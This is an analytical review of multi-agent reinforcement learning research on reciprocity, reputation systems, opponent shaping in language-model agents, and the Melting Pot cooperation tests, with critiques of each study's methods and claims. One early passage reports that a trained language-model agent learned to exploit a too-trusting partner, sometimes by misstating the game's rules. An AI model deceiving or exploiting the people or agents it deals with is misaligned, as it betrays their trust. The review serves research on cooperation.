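In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors earn 1.0. In the other game, players divide items that they value differently, and two greedy players earn 82.5. Training partly against earlier versions of the agent made a large difference to the full method's results in that game, but without the reciprocity term it produced no cooperation in either game.

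This is compatible with Weis and colleagues' finding that varied opponents were enough. Earlier versions of a model that is learning to defect mostly defect too, whereas some random strategies reciprocate. Piche and colleagues did not train their models against random strategies. They also did not test the effect of knowing a partner's identity, because their models always faced a single opponent.

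A new model trained on its own reward learned to cooperate when its partner was a frozen Advantage Alignment model, which reciprocates. When the partner was a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which was too trusting, the new model learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules. Advantage Alignment was not fully reliable, however. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down.

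Memory across episodes has made language models better at exploitation, much as it did for smaller networks. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small language model as a shaper and another as a naive learner. Each trial had five 20-round episodes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a count, carried over between episodes, of how often each combination of moves had occurred. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round, and mutual defection earned each 1. The shaper earned 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10, while two naive learners playing each other earned 1 each.

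To test whether the extra information explained this, the researchers gave one of two naive learners the same kind of count, but reset it after every episode. Both learners still earned 1, so a better record of the current episode was not enough. But the learner with the count also updated its weights after every episode, as its partner did, so it had no reason to give up reward in one episode to earn more in the next. The test therefore can't show whether the shaper depended more on its longer memory or on its longer-term reward.

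The same shaper also led its partner to cooperate in every run, but only after the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then earned 5.88 and its partner 2.86. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not report pairing two shapers, so their results don't show whether mutual extortion leads to cooperation in language models.

Advantage Alignment can in principle handle larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for any number of agents, with a separate term for each co-player's advantage, but it multiplies every term by the same sum of the agent's own earlier advantages. This gives the agent a reason to respond to how well it has been treated overall, but no reason to work out who was responsible. If one co-player has recently helped the agent by 3 points and another has hurt it by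 1, the sum is positive, so training reinforces helping both. The Reciprocators described earlier keep a separate balance for each partner, so in a group they would return the help and the harm to the right players.

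## Can agents learn to act on a partner's reputation?

Agents can learn to cooperate with partners of good reputation and defect against the rest. But selfish learners often ignore reputations unless enough of their partners already act on them or the designer changes the reward. A reputation reward also helped in Clean Up, but it only pushed each agent to match its group's contributions. In the experiments below, agents can see a partner's reputation before deciding how to treat that partner.

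### A fixed rule for assigning reputations

The simplest designs give agents a ready-made assessment rule, so they only have to learn what to do with the resulting labels. Four well-known rules judge a player's latest move as follows:

| The player's move | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
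| Defects against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defects against a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

A discriminator is a player that cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. It keeps its good label after defecting against a bad partner under stern judging and simple standing, but loses that label under the other two rules.

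In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) applied stern judging to ten selfish Q-learners. Each episode had 200 encounters between random partners, who played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only their own label and their partner's. Most agents learned to defect regardless of the labels. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, stern judging worked hardly any better than a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent. Evolutionary models, in which players copy others who are doing well, had predicted about 70 per cent at a ratio of five.

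The learners failed for a familiar reason. A good label is worth nothing if nobody acts on labels, and untrained agents don't.

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed discriminators. Cooperation rose suddenly once these made up 20 per cent of the population, and the learners became discriminators too. This is almost exactly the threshold predicted by the condition used earlier, dq ≥ c/b. When a learner cooperates with a partner who has a good label, it lowers its own payoff by 1 but gets a good label for its next encounter, where it gains 5 if the next partner is a discriminator. The expected gain is only about 0.6 if one of the other nine agents is a discriminator, but 5 × 2/9, or about 1.1, if two are, which makes cooperation just worthwhile.

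The experimenters also tried changing the reward, to

R = αU + (1 − α)S

where U is the agent's payoff from the encounter and S is what it would have earned against a copy of itself. At a ratio of five, an agent that cooperates with its copy gets S = 4, and one that defects gets 0. With α = 0.6, switching from defection to cooperation therefore costs the agent 0.6 through U and adds 1.6 through S. This "introspective" reward raised cooperation to as much as 75 per cent.

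Cooperation went no higher partly because the labels have no built-in meaning. Agents that cooperate only with partners labelled "bad" can also sustain cooperation under stern judging, because the rule then labels them all bad. If half the population learns this convention and half learns the usual one, each agent cooperates only with its own half. In a group of ten, that limits cooperation to four encounters in nine. Fixed discriminators solve this problem by showing the other agents which label to reward. When they made up 5 per cent of the population, adding introspection produced at least 90 per cent cooperation.

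### Different rules and different learners

The choice of rule also matters. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, trained 50 Q-learners, 45 in a majority group and five in a minority. In each interaction, a donor saw the recipient's reputation and whether the two belonged to the same group, then decided whether to help. The learning rule credited any help an agent received to its own last decision as a donor, so agents could more easily connect good behaviour with later rewards.

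The table compares the cooperation rates these agents reached with the highest stable rates in an evolutionary analysis. The benefit was ten times the cost, and each rule applied the same standard to behaviour towards both groups.

| Assessment rule | Evolutionary analysis | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 97% | 65% |
| Simple standing | 97% | 9% |
| Shunning | 33% | 12% |
| Image scoring | 0% | 10% |

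The lowest cooperation rates are barely above what random exploration would produce. Simple standing did so much worse than stern judging that Smit and Santos concluded learners need a strict rule. Even with stern judging, cooperation depended on how many agents started out as discriminators when benefits were lower.

Newer experiments are more encouraging. Chiva Gil (2026) reports in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that 500 Q-learners reached cooperation under both stern judging and simple standing. Under both norms, discrimination and defection competed at first, but once enough agents discriminated, the rest quickly followed. Stern judging needed fewer discriminators to reach this tipping point.

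Chiva Gil also found that details of the learning algorithm affected whether a population got that far. Adding randomness to the updates helped, as did making their size depend on how often an agent had tried a move in a given situation. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to the algorithms used. Selfish agents can learn to use reputations without an extra reward, at least when a central rule assigns the labels accurately and everyone can see them.

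Learning to act on a partner's reputation is much harder if the agents must also judge each other. Anastassacos and colleagues had a randomly chosen third agent label the players after each encounter. Judges received no reward for judging well, and the population went back to defecting. Making half the population fixed discriminators raised cooperation among the learners only to 30 per cent. Adding introspection raised it to 80 per cent, and about three-quarters of the time the agents settled on image scoring, which ignores the partner's reputation.

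### Reputation that scales the reward

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reason both to judge others and to care about being judged. In their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), each agent has one network that chooses its moves and another that scores its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of its neighbours' scores, and it scales the agent's reward:

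r = βrₑ + (1 − β)Prₑ

Here rₑ is the game's own reward. If β is 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps all of its reward, and one with a reputation of 0 keeps half.

The scoring network learns from the difference between what the agent earned from one neighbour and its average across all neighbours, with a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' scores. The printed formula sums these differences over all neighbours, which would always give zero, so the agents presumably learned from each difference separately.

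In the main experiments, 400 agents occupied a grid and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. Each agent made one move per round, which applied to all four. It could respond to its neighbourhood as a whole, but it couldn't cooperate with a good neighbour while defecting against a bad one. These are the cooperation rates after training:

| What agents saw and learned from | Benefit 11 times the cost | Benefit 4.3 times the cost |
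|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' past moves, game's reward | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputations, game's reward | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Reputations, scaled reward (LR2) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The middle row is the most direct evidence on whether information is enough. When cooperation required little sacrifice, agents that only saw reputations learned to cooperate almost all the time, although neither they nor their partners received a bonus for good conduct in their reward for moves. When it required more sacrifice, they needed the scaled reward.

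Scaling rewards by reputation encourages cooperation by changing the game's payoffs. In the version with the stronger incentive to defect, an agent surrounded by cooperators gets 1 from each neighbour if it cooperates and 1.3 if it defects. With β = 0.5, a cooperator with a perfect reputation still gets 1, but a defector with a reputation of 0 gets only 0.65. Cooperation then gives the higher reward even if the neighbours never respond to the agent's reputation. With β = 0.7, the defector gets 0.91, so cooperation has only a small advantage, which disappears if neighbours are slow to give cooperators a perfect reputation. In nearly the same game, Ren and colleagues found that raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced cooperation from 0.98 to 0.15.

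They also compared the learned scores with fixed assessment rules. T is what an agent earns by defecting against a cooperator, and mutual cooperation pays 1:

| How agents acquired reputations | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores (LR2, β = 0.6) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
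| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LR2's learned scores barely beat image scoring in these figures, and simple standing did better than both at the two highest temptations. These results don't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that LR2 consistently does better than fixed rules. LR2 would easily beat the fixed rules with β = 0.5, but they might also improve if reputation had more weight in the reward.

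LR2 is fragile in other ways. Cooperation fell to zero when each agent had eight random opponents per round instead of four. On the grid, at the lowest temptation, cooperation fell from 0.82 to 0.35 when 10 per cent of the agents maximised only the game's reward, and to zero when 30 per cent did. Lin and colleagues tested LR2 with a single learner among agents that followed fixed norms, and the learner ended up treating them all alike. This was a hard test, because LR2 relies on neighbours learning to judge one another.

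Song and colleagues object that LR2 can punish the wrong agents, because being exploited lowers an agent's reward more when the agent has a good reputation. Suppose an agent cooperates, its partner defects, and the agent loses 0.1. With β = 0.5, the loss counts as 0.05 if the agent's reputation is 0, but as the full 0.1 if its reputation is 1.

The objection is right about losses, but the formula also scales gains. In the same game, mutual cooperation earns 0.4, which counts as 0.2 at a reputation of 0 and as 0.4 at a reputation of 1. A good reputation therefore hurts an agent that is mostly losing but helps one that is mostly gaining, so the problem is worst early in training, when a cooperator meets few other cooperators.

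### Learning the rule and the policy together

The alternative that Song and colleagues propose is COOPER, short for "cooperation with emergent reputation". Its agents learn both how to assess partners and how to treat them, using only the game's reward. Each agent keeps an assessment of every other agent, between −1 and 1, and goes through three steps whenever it meets a partner:

1. A gossip module combines the agent's assessments with those of its neighbours in a social network.
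2. The policy chooses a move, based on the agent's assessment of its partner and an estimate of its own reputation.
3. A direct-experience module revises the assessment of that partner, using both players' moves in their last two encounters.

During training, the policy receives the revised assessment from the third step instead of the one it used when choosing its move. Training on the reward can then adjust all three parts together, because changing how the agent assesses partners changes the moves the policy would make. One drawback is that the revised assessment already reflects the move that training is meant to improve, which is information the agent could not have had when it chose that move.

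The direct-experience module can only use a two-encounter record if partners meet often enough to fill it. The appendix makes clear that all ten agents play at every step, which gives the five to six meetings per pair mentioned earlier (50/9, or about 5.6, in a 50-step episode). About 98 per cent of pairs meet at least twice, and the record fills after 18 steps on average, leaving three or four meetings in which the agent can act on a full record. The main description could be read to mean that only one pair plays at each step. In that case, each of the 45 possible pairs would meet about 1.1 times per episode on average, and seven in ten would never fill their record.

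### Results with ten agents

In the donation game, cooperating gave the partner 0.5 and usually reduced the agent's own payoff by 0.3, a much less favourable ratio than in the other reputation experiments. Ten COOPER agents learning together cooperated 73 per cent of the time on a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few. They cooperated less when every agent could gossip with every other agent.

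It also fell in larger populations, to 40 per cent with 30 agents and 34 per cent with 60, although the experimenters lengthened the episodes so that each pair still met about five times. They suggest that gossip took longer to spread. The larger populations also trained for the same number of steps, which may have been too few.

Cooperation depended heavily on the starting assessments. It was 73 per cent when they all began at 0, 56 per cent at −1 and 38 per cent at 1.

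In the Coin Game, a version of the Coins game described earlier, COOPER agents again cooperated more than the alternatives, but only moderately more. Song and colleagues think the agents needed more information about past behaviour.

For comparison, they trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm on which COOPER is based, but without the two assessment modules. These agents learned to defect in the donation game even when cooperation cost only 0.1. According to the appendix, they received the same observations as COOPER agents, including reputations. This may not show that an ordinary learner ignores reputations, because the appendix doesn't explain how reputations changed when no agent had a module for updating them. If they all stayed at 0, they gave the PPO agents no information about their partners.

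The experimenters also removed one module at a time. Cooperation fell noticeably without gossip, most of all on scale-free networks, and never emerged without direct experience. The failure without direct experience was almost inevitable, because information about anyone's moves enters the assessments only that way, and without it agents exchange opinions unrelated to what anyone did.

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied how far gossip spread. Each agent averaged its opinion of a player with the opinions of all agents within a set distance, which ranged from too short to include anyone else to long enough to include the entire population. The distance affected cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with changing groups and in Harvest, where gossip also made agents more peaceful. But the designers supplied the rule for forming opinions, and reputation changed the agents' reward, so these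 agents had more help than COOPER's.

COOPER agents also have to report their opinions honestly. When Song and colleagues let them misreport, cooperation fell from 73 to 47 per cent. Lin and colleagues show that a selfish agent can learn what to report. After receiving a gift, their agent sent a signal about the donor, and it learned which signals to send only from their eventual effect on its own reward. However, its partners followed fixed norms, so the signals already had meanings for it to learn.

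### Is the learned norm a form of reciprocity?

COOPER's agents often helped one another, but their cooperation rates don't show that they favoured those who had helped. In the fully connected network, agents tended to alternate between cooperating with and defecting on the same partner.

In Song and colleagues' summary of the norm for two players, an agent cooperates if its assessment of its partner is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6, with a gradual change in between. After the encounter, the agent lowers the assessment by about 1 if it cooperated and raises it by about 1 if it defected, regardless of what the partner did.

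Two agents that begin with assessments of 0 both cooperate, which lowers the assessments to −1. At their next meeting they both defect, and the assessments return to 0. They continue to alternate, earning 0.2 when they cooperate and nothing when they defect.

The paper describes this as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. In the paper's argument, an agent that defects once when it should have cooperated earns 0.5, then loses 0.3 in the next meeting, when it cooperates and its partner defects. The total is 0.2, the same as before.

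A permanent defector does better than an agent that follows the norm. The defector's partner still alternates, so the defector earns 0.5 instead of 0.2 in every second meeting. Under the stated rules, the norm is therefore not an equilibrium.

The agent is equally likely to cooperate whether its partner cooperated or defected, so it isn't reciprocating either. In Wolfe and Plotkin's terms, its degree of reciprocity is 0. With a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.5, that degree would have to be at least 0.6 to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner.

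Both agents help at the same time and then both stop. This is closer to turn-taking, but not quite the same, because agents taking turns would alternate between helping and receiving. Each agent in effect follows its own schedule for each partner, with the "reputation" recording what the agent itself did last, so it treats partners differently but not according to whether they deserve help.

In the scale-free network, agents with few connections always cooperated unless both players had cooperated last time, when they cooperated only sometimes. After cooperating, they were therefore more likely to cooperate again if their partner had defected than if it had cooperated, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation.

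The two-player summary may be too simple. It omits gossip, which might still damage a defector's reputation, and Song and colleagues note that an agent's estimate of its own reputation also affects its moves. But any evidence that cooperation depended on partners' conduct would have to come from these omitted parts.

COOPER agents responded more sensibly to partners that already had a norm. The experimenters placed one learner among two unconditional cooperators, two agents that cooperated only with partners of high reputation, and five that played tit-for-tat unless a partner's reputation was too low. The learner assessed the three types differently. It cooperated at a high rate with the seven agents whose behaviour depended on its reputation, and slightly less with the two unconditional cooperators. This response is selfish, not a reward for past kindness, but it shows that the method can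 produce different behaviour towards different partners when the agent has a reason to treat them differently.

### Keeping each partner's record separate

None of these agents had to work out which record belonged to which partner. With a fixed assessment rule, the environment attaches the current label to each partner, and in LR2 it supplies the neighbours' reputations. A COOPER agent has a separate entry for each partner. When it meets agent 7, the program retrieves agent 7's entry, passes it to the policy, and stores the new moves there. The agent learns how to revise and use an entry, but it can't confuse one partner's entry with another's.

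Baker's agents had to keep any record of a partner's past behavior in their recurrent state, so they could match a partner with the wrong record. An agent in Clean Up could make the same mistake when it saw several players at once and had to connect what each player was doing with what that player had done earlier. COOPER's Coin Game takes place in a similar simulated world, but it has only two players, and the agent is given the right partner's record.

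## What do the Melting Pot tests show about cooperating with strangers?

In the Melting Pot tests, agents trained by standard methods usually do badly in social dilemmas with unfamiliar partners. The tests show much less about whether agents recognise individuals. In the games with more than two players, the reciprocating strangers respond to how others behave without tracking who did what.

### Training with one group and testing with another

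Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced the suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to measure how well agents cope with players they have never met. The agents being tested, called the focal population, train in a substrate, the game world with its map, objects and rules. For the test, the experimenters add a background population of fixed players. The substrate and the background population together form a scenario.

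Agents can train in the substrate without limit, but never with the background players, and their weights stay frozen during the test. An agent therefore has to work out during the episode how a stranger behaves.

In a resident test, focal players outnumber background players and have to keep cooperating despite a few newcomers. In a visitor test, focal players are the minority and have to adapt to the majority's habits. The 2021 version also had a test in which every player was a copy of the same agent, which exposed agents that did well only if others did a different part of the work.

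A population's score is the average total reward of its focal players, and the background players' rewards don't count. The experimenters rescale this average so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly in that scenario.

The designers usually build a background player by training a network on goals they choose. For more complex behaviour, they add a short script that switches between goals when certain events happen. The simulator sends these events to the script, so a player that cleans only when others clean doesn't have to see them cleaning. Leibo and colleagues note that events can depend on which players are involved, so a designer could build a player that holds a grudge against one individual.

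### The Prisoner's Dilemma for two players and for eight

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players walk around collecting green "cooperate" and red "defect" resources, then fire a beam at another player to interact. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. The mix of resources a player carries determines how cooperative its choice is. Each player starts with one resource of each colour, so one that collects five more green resources is 6/7 cooperative. It scores about 2.8 points with a partner carrying the same mix, but only 0.6 with a partner that collected five red ones.

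An agent can therefore tell from its reward how its partner behaved. It may also see this directly. In *The Matrix*, an independent port of the two-player game, each player observes both players' inventories from an interaction.

*Melting Pot 2.0* has a two-player version, called Repeated, and an eight-player version, called Arena. Episodes last at least 1,000 steps and then have a 10 per cent chance of ending after each further 100, which gives about 2,000 steps on average. The last two rows for Arena are calculated from these rules:

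| | Repeated | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 8 |
| Steps out of play after an interaction | 5 | 50 |
| Interactions per player in an episode | Usually more than 50 | At most about 40 |
| Interactions with the same partner | All of them | Fewer than 6 on average |

An agent has much more reason to remember a partner in Repeated than in Arena. With 50 interactions in an average episode of Repeated, one occurs about every 40 steps. At the baseline agents' discount factor of 0.99, the next interaction has about 67 per cent of the weight of the current one. In Arena, an agent that chose partners at random would wait at least 350 steps on average to meet the same one again, and that meeting would have only 3 per cent of the weight. If a partner responds to one defection by defecting forever, steady cooperation is worthwhile only when this weight is at least 50 per cent. An agent in Arena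 therefore has almost no incentive to worry about retaliation from one particular partner.

Repeated meetings were even rarer in the original 2021 game, which had only an eight-player version. The loser of an interaction left the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, so there were typically about four rounds of play.

An agent in Arena, unlike one in Repeated, would need an identity signal to keep a record of each partner. The designers don't describe the avatars in this game or in Clean Up, so their report leaves open whether agents in either can tell individuals apart by sight. They say that players "all look the same" in Pure Coordination: Arena, a related eight-player game. In the Arena version of Bach or Stravinsky, an avatar's colour shows only which of two roles the player has.

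Even without an identity signal, an agent can watch which resources a player is collecting and decide how to treat it on that basis.

### Reciprocating strangers in two-player games

In several of the two-player scenarios, the partner reciprocates. One partner plays tit-for-tat. A "hair-trigger grim" partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for the rest of the episode, while a more tolerant version waits for a second defection.

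The following table gives an agent's average points per interaction over 50 interactions. It assumes that players always cooperate or defect fully:

| Partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects | Agent cooperates once, then copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Hair-trigger grim | 3 | 1.08 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1.08 | 3 |
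| Average | 2.25 | 2.04 | 2.50 |

An agent that always cooperates scores as well with the reciprocating partners as one that copies its partner's last move, so a high score with these partners doesn't show that an agent remembers anything. The two agents' scores differ only when they also face defectors.

An agent also can't safely find out whether a cooperative partner would tolerate defection. Over 50 interactions, steady cooperation earns 150 points with either an unconditional cooperator or a partner that stops cooperating for good after one defection. Steady defection earns 250 points with the first but only 54 with the second. The two partners behave identically until the agent defects, and by then it can't regain the second partner's cooperation.

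Another partner is a better test of conditional cooperation. It defects at first, but switches to tit-for-tat if the agent punishes it by defecting too. To do well, an agent must punish the partner and then cooperate again. The partner keeps exploiting an agent that always cooperates, while an agent that never forgives gets stuck in mutual defection.

Coins has similar scenarios. A generous partner retaliates only after the agent takes three of its coins within 150 steps, and a harsh one retaliates after a single coin. Some partners start by going out of their way to take the agent's coins, even when this hurts them.

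### Reciprocity towards a group

Once the grim players in Arena have suffered enough defections, they defect against everyone for the rest of the episode, not just the players that defected against them. If a visitor defects against a player that retaliates after one defection, that player will defect against others, which will then start defecting too. A single defection could lead the whole population to defect against one another, even though none of them recognises the visitor.

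Recognising other players would raise scores only slightly in the Arena scenario where six focal players meet two constant defectors. The designers suggest that the focal players should cooperate first, then defect only against those that defected against them. If all players meet equally often, a focal player that cooperates with everyone earns an average of 15/7, or 2.14, points per interaction. One that recognises the defectors perfectly from the start and defects only against them earns 17/7, or 2.43.

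In Clean Up, the reciprocators respond to how many others are cleaning:

| Focal players | Reciprocators | When a reciprocator cleans |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | When at least two others clean |
| 6 | 1 | For the first 200 steps, then when at least two others clean |
| 6 | 1 | When at least three others clean |
| 5 | 2 | When at least three others clean |
| 2 | 5 | When at least three others clean |

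These reciprocators respond the same way no matter which players are cleaning. A focal player that has cleaned all episode gets the same treatment as one that has only eaten, since both benefit from the apples. All seven players share one world for the whole episode, so agents have plenty of time to observe one another, but these scenarios don't reward them for building an individual reputation.

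A scenario in Boat Race tests memory for a particular partner more directly. Six players cross a river in pairs, eight times per episode. Of the focal player's five companions, one always rows properly and the other four always row inefficiently. If the agent could choose any partner each time, it would get the good rower in an average of 1.6 races by choosing randomly, and six by trying each companion in turn and then staying with the good one. Each race takes 300 steps, including partner choice, so the agent would have to remember its choice for much longer than the 100-step sequences on which the baselines trained.

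### How the baseline agents did

For its baselines, *Melting Pot 2.0* trained selfish agents with each of three learning algorithms, as well as "prosocial" agents that shared their rewards during training.

In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Prosocial agents also did best in Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. But across the whole suite, selfish agents scored higher on average.

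None of the agents learned to cooperate in Coins, although their normalised scores looked good. The random agent, which sets the bottom of the scale, had a large negative score, so even defectors that earned around zero looked successful. For example, if a random agent scores −100 and the best agent scores 20, an agent that scores 0 gets a normalised score of 0.83.

Learning to cooperate during training may not prepare an agent for strangers. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues found that some prosocial agents did as well as selfish ones in training on Stag Hunt and on Bach or Stravinsky, but scored closer to random in the Melting Pot tests. These agents had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. The researchers point out that agents need to encounter behaviour in training similar to what they will meet in the tests.

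The exploiters trained with the strangers they were tested with. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, they did better than random agents in every Clean Up scenario except one with three free riders. Selfish agents that trained with reciprocating cleaners therefore earned more than random agents. But they may have done this partly by eating apples while the others cleaned, so their scores don't establish that they reciprocated.

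The results also can't show whether memory helped, because every trained baseline had an LSTM. The random agent can't serve as the comparison without memory, because it also ignores what it currently observes.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used four substrates: Clean Up, the Arena version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour. They can also break through the walls and permanently remove one another from the game.

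Teams developed their agents using 22 public scenarios, and 23 teams reached the final evaluation on 51 others. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. However, teams had already received scores on 12 of the final scenarios and had been able to adjust their agents. The organisers also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

The highest-scoring entry, from a team called Marlshmallows, used a separate set of hand-written rules for each game and no learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents preferred red resources, so they mostly tried to defect. In a statistical analysis of eight entries, the top-ranked one did worst in this game but well enough in the others to win.

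Another hand-written entry, monkey_king, did cooperate conditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents began by cooperating and switched to defection after other players repeatedly defected against them. Like the grim background players, they then defected against everyone.

A team called MeltingTeam wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and defect against strangers, but judged that using images to tell the two apart was too difficult, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everybody.

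### Lining up in Clean Up

In one Clean Up scenario, the background players cleaned if a focal player started cleaning. Trivedi and colleagues describe focal players that first formed a line to recognise their own side, then prompted the strangers to clean and switched to eating apples themselves.

This behaviour was almost certainly programmed. The organisers don't name the team, but they describe two entries whose agents lined up, Marlshmallows and monkey_king, and both were hand-coded.

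The Marlshmallows agents walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others became full-time harvesters. The monkey_king agents lined up by step 30 and divided the work according to how many teammates had arrived. With three, for example, one cleaned and two ate. Standing in the line marked a player as a teammate, because a stranger would be unlikely to stand there at the right time, but it didn't show which teammate the player was.

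A Marlshmallows cleaner left for the orchard after seeing two or three other players in the water within the past 20 steps. It returned to cleaning if it was on the grass and had seen no apples for three steps. If reciprocating strangers joined it in the river, the first rule would make it leave them to do the work, although neither team's published rules explicitly instruct agents to trick strangers into cleaning.

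Teams used similar signals in Territory: Rooms. Agents from the Marlshmallows team opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of paint. If a neighbour didn't do the same, they treated it as a stranger. In one game, two focal agents worked together to kill the only background player, then shared its territory.

A team called rookie trained neural networks with recurrent memory, but it also relied on prearranged behaviour to identify teammates. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents were supposed to turn blue, an unpopular colour, but the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and performed poorly. None of the entries that were described in detail learned to recognise teammates on its own.

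### Why exploiting strangers can raise the score

The scoring rule counts only the focal players' rewards, so agents can score higher by exploiting reciprocators. Suppose two focal players visit a group of five reciprocators and get them to do the cleaning. If the visitors eat 150 apples each and the reciprocators eat 20 each, the visitors score 150 and the whole group collects 400 apples. If all seven shared the work and collected 70 apples each, the group would collect 490, but the visitors would score only 70.

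The designers anticipated this in the scenario where two visitors join five reciprocators. Once the reciprocators start cleaning, each sees enough others cleaning to continue, and the designers note that the visitors can then "safely free-ride". (They also write that at least three focal players must clean first, which is impossible with only two.)

Free-riding can sometimes help the group. In another scenario, four altruistic background players clean constantly and rarely eat, so the visitors help most by eating apples that would otherwise go uneaten. Readers can't distinguish this from exploitation by the visitors' focal score alone, so they also need the background players' rewards.

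Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal scores often left the background players with low returns. The problem was worst with hand-coded agents. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, but they had not accounted for teams writing rules to do so.

The two measures also ranked agents differently in 2021, when Leibo and colleagues found that selfish agents generally had higher focal scores than prosocial ones, but that background players earned more on average when their visitors were prosocial.

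## How can one tell whether an agent recognises an individual?

An agent may cooperate more with one partner than with another because it remembers what that individual did, because it responds to a marker that several players share, or because it responds only to what the partner is doing at that moment. The contest agents used a shared marker in Clean Up, where they lined up to recognise their own side. All three explanations can produce the same cooperation rates, so an experimenter has to change what the agent sees or remembers to tell them apart.

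### Reacting to the present

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes four agents, each with its own network and an LSTM, trained to forage for fruit and greens. At night the agents gathered around a campfire to avoid a penalty for being in the dark. Eating both foods together earned 1 point a step, compared with 0.1 for eating only one, so agents that had gathered different foods could gain by trading. In four of five runs they formed two trading pairs. Partners stood a cell apart, each dropped half a unit of food, and then swapped places to collect what the other had dropped.

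The experimenters took control of one partner and made it cheat, either by taking back its own offer or by taking the other agent's without leaving anything. In every pair, the other agent withdrew its offer in time. To do this, it only had to see that the food it expected was missing, so the withdrawal need not have been a response to a dishonest partner.

Garbus and Pollack also kept agents' usual partners away from the fire, to see whether agents from different pairs would trade. Usual partners exchanged close to the best possible amount, about 4.5 units of each food over three nights. With substitute partners, some agents traded nearly as much and many traded nothing. Each agent occupied a fixed place in the others' input, so an agent could have learned a separate habit for each individual. But a trade with a substitute could also fail because the two agents' habits didn't fit together.

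Better evidence that agents treat individuals differently comes from tests in which the experimenters made agents steal from the opposite pair. Some pairs guarded their food against one outsider but ignored another. Garbus and Pollack don't report how often this happened.

### Choosing partners by colour

In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents choose partners by their conduct or by a visible marker that correlates with it. They used a version of Boat Race, the six-player river-crossing game described earlier, with apples as the reward. If both partners paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. If either flails, the boat has a 10 per cent chance of moving at each step, and a partner that is paddling loses 0.5 points.

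The game is a Stag Hunt, a milder dilemma than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Paddling is best with a partner that paddles, so an agent has no incentive to exploit a cooperator, but flailing is safer with a partner that flails. An agent that joined three paddlers and two flailers would earn about 800 points by paddling and 490 by flailing. Its main problem is finding a good partner.

Every player was purple or teal and wore a badge, a pattern of four dark or light pixels that identified the player for the whole episode. An agent could therefore remember which badge belonged to a good rower, or it could choose partners by colour alone.

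The researchers calculated what better information would be worth in a simplified version of the game, where mutual cooperation pays 3, cooperating with a defector pays 0, and half of first partners cooperate:

| How the agent chooses partners | Total over 2 races | Total over 8 races |
|---|---|---|
| By colour, ignoring conduct | 3 | 12 |
| By colour, but leaves a partner that defects | 3.75 | 21 |
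| By colour at first, then by everyone's observed conduct | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Always finds a cooperator | 6 | 24 |

The learners trained with a community of 20 fixed players, ten purple and ten teal. Ten of the players always paddled and ten always flailed. The number of purple paddlers varied from none to ten, which gave 11 communities. With five purple paddlers, colour did not predict behaviour. With eight, a purple player was four times as likely to paddle as a teal one. With none or ten, colour predicted behaviour perfectly.

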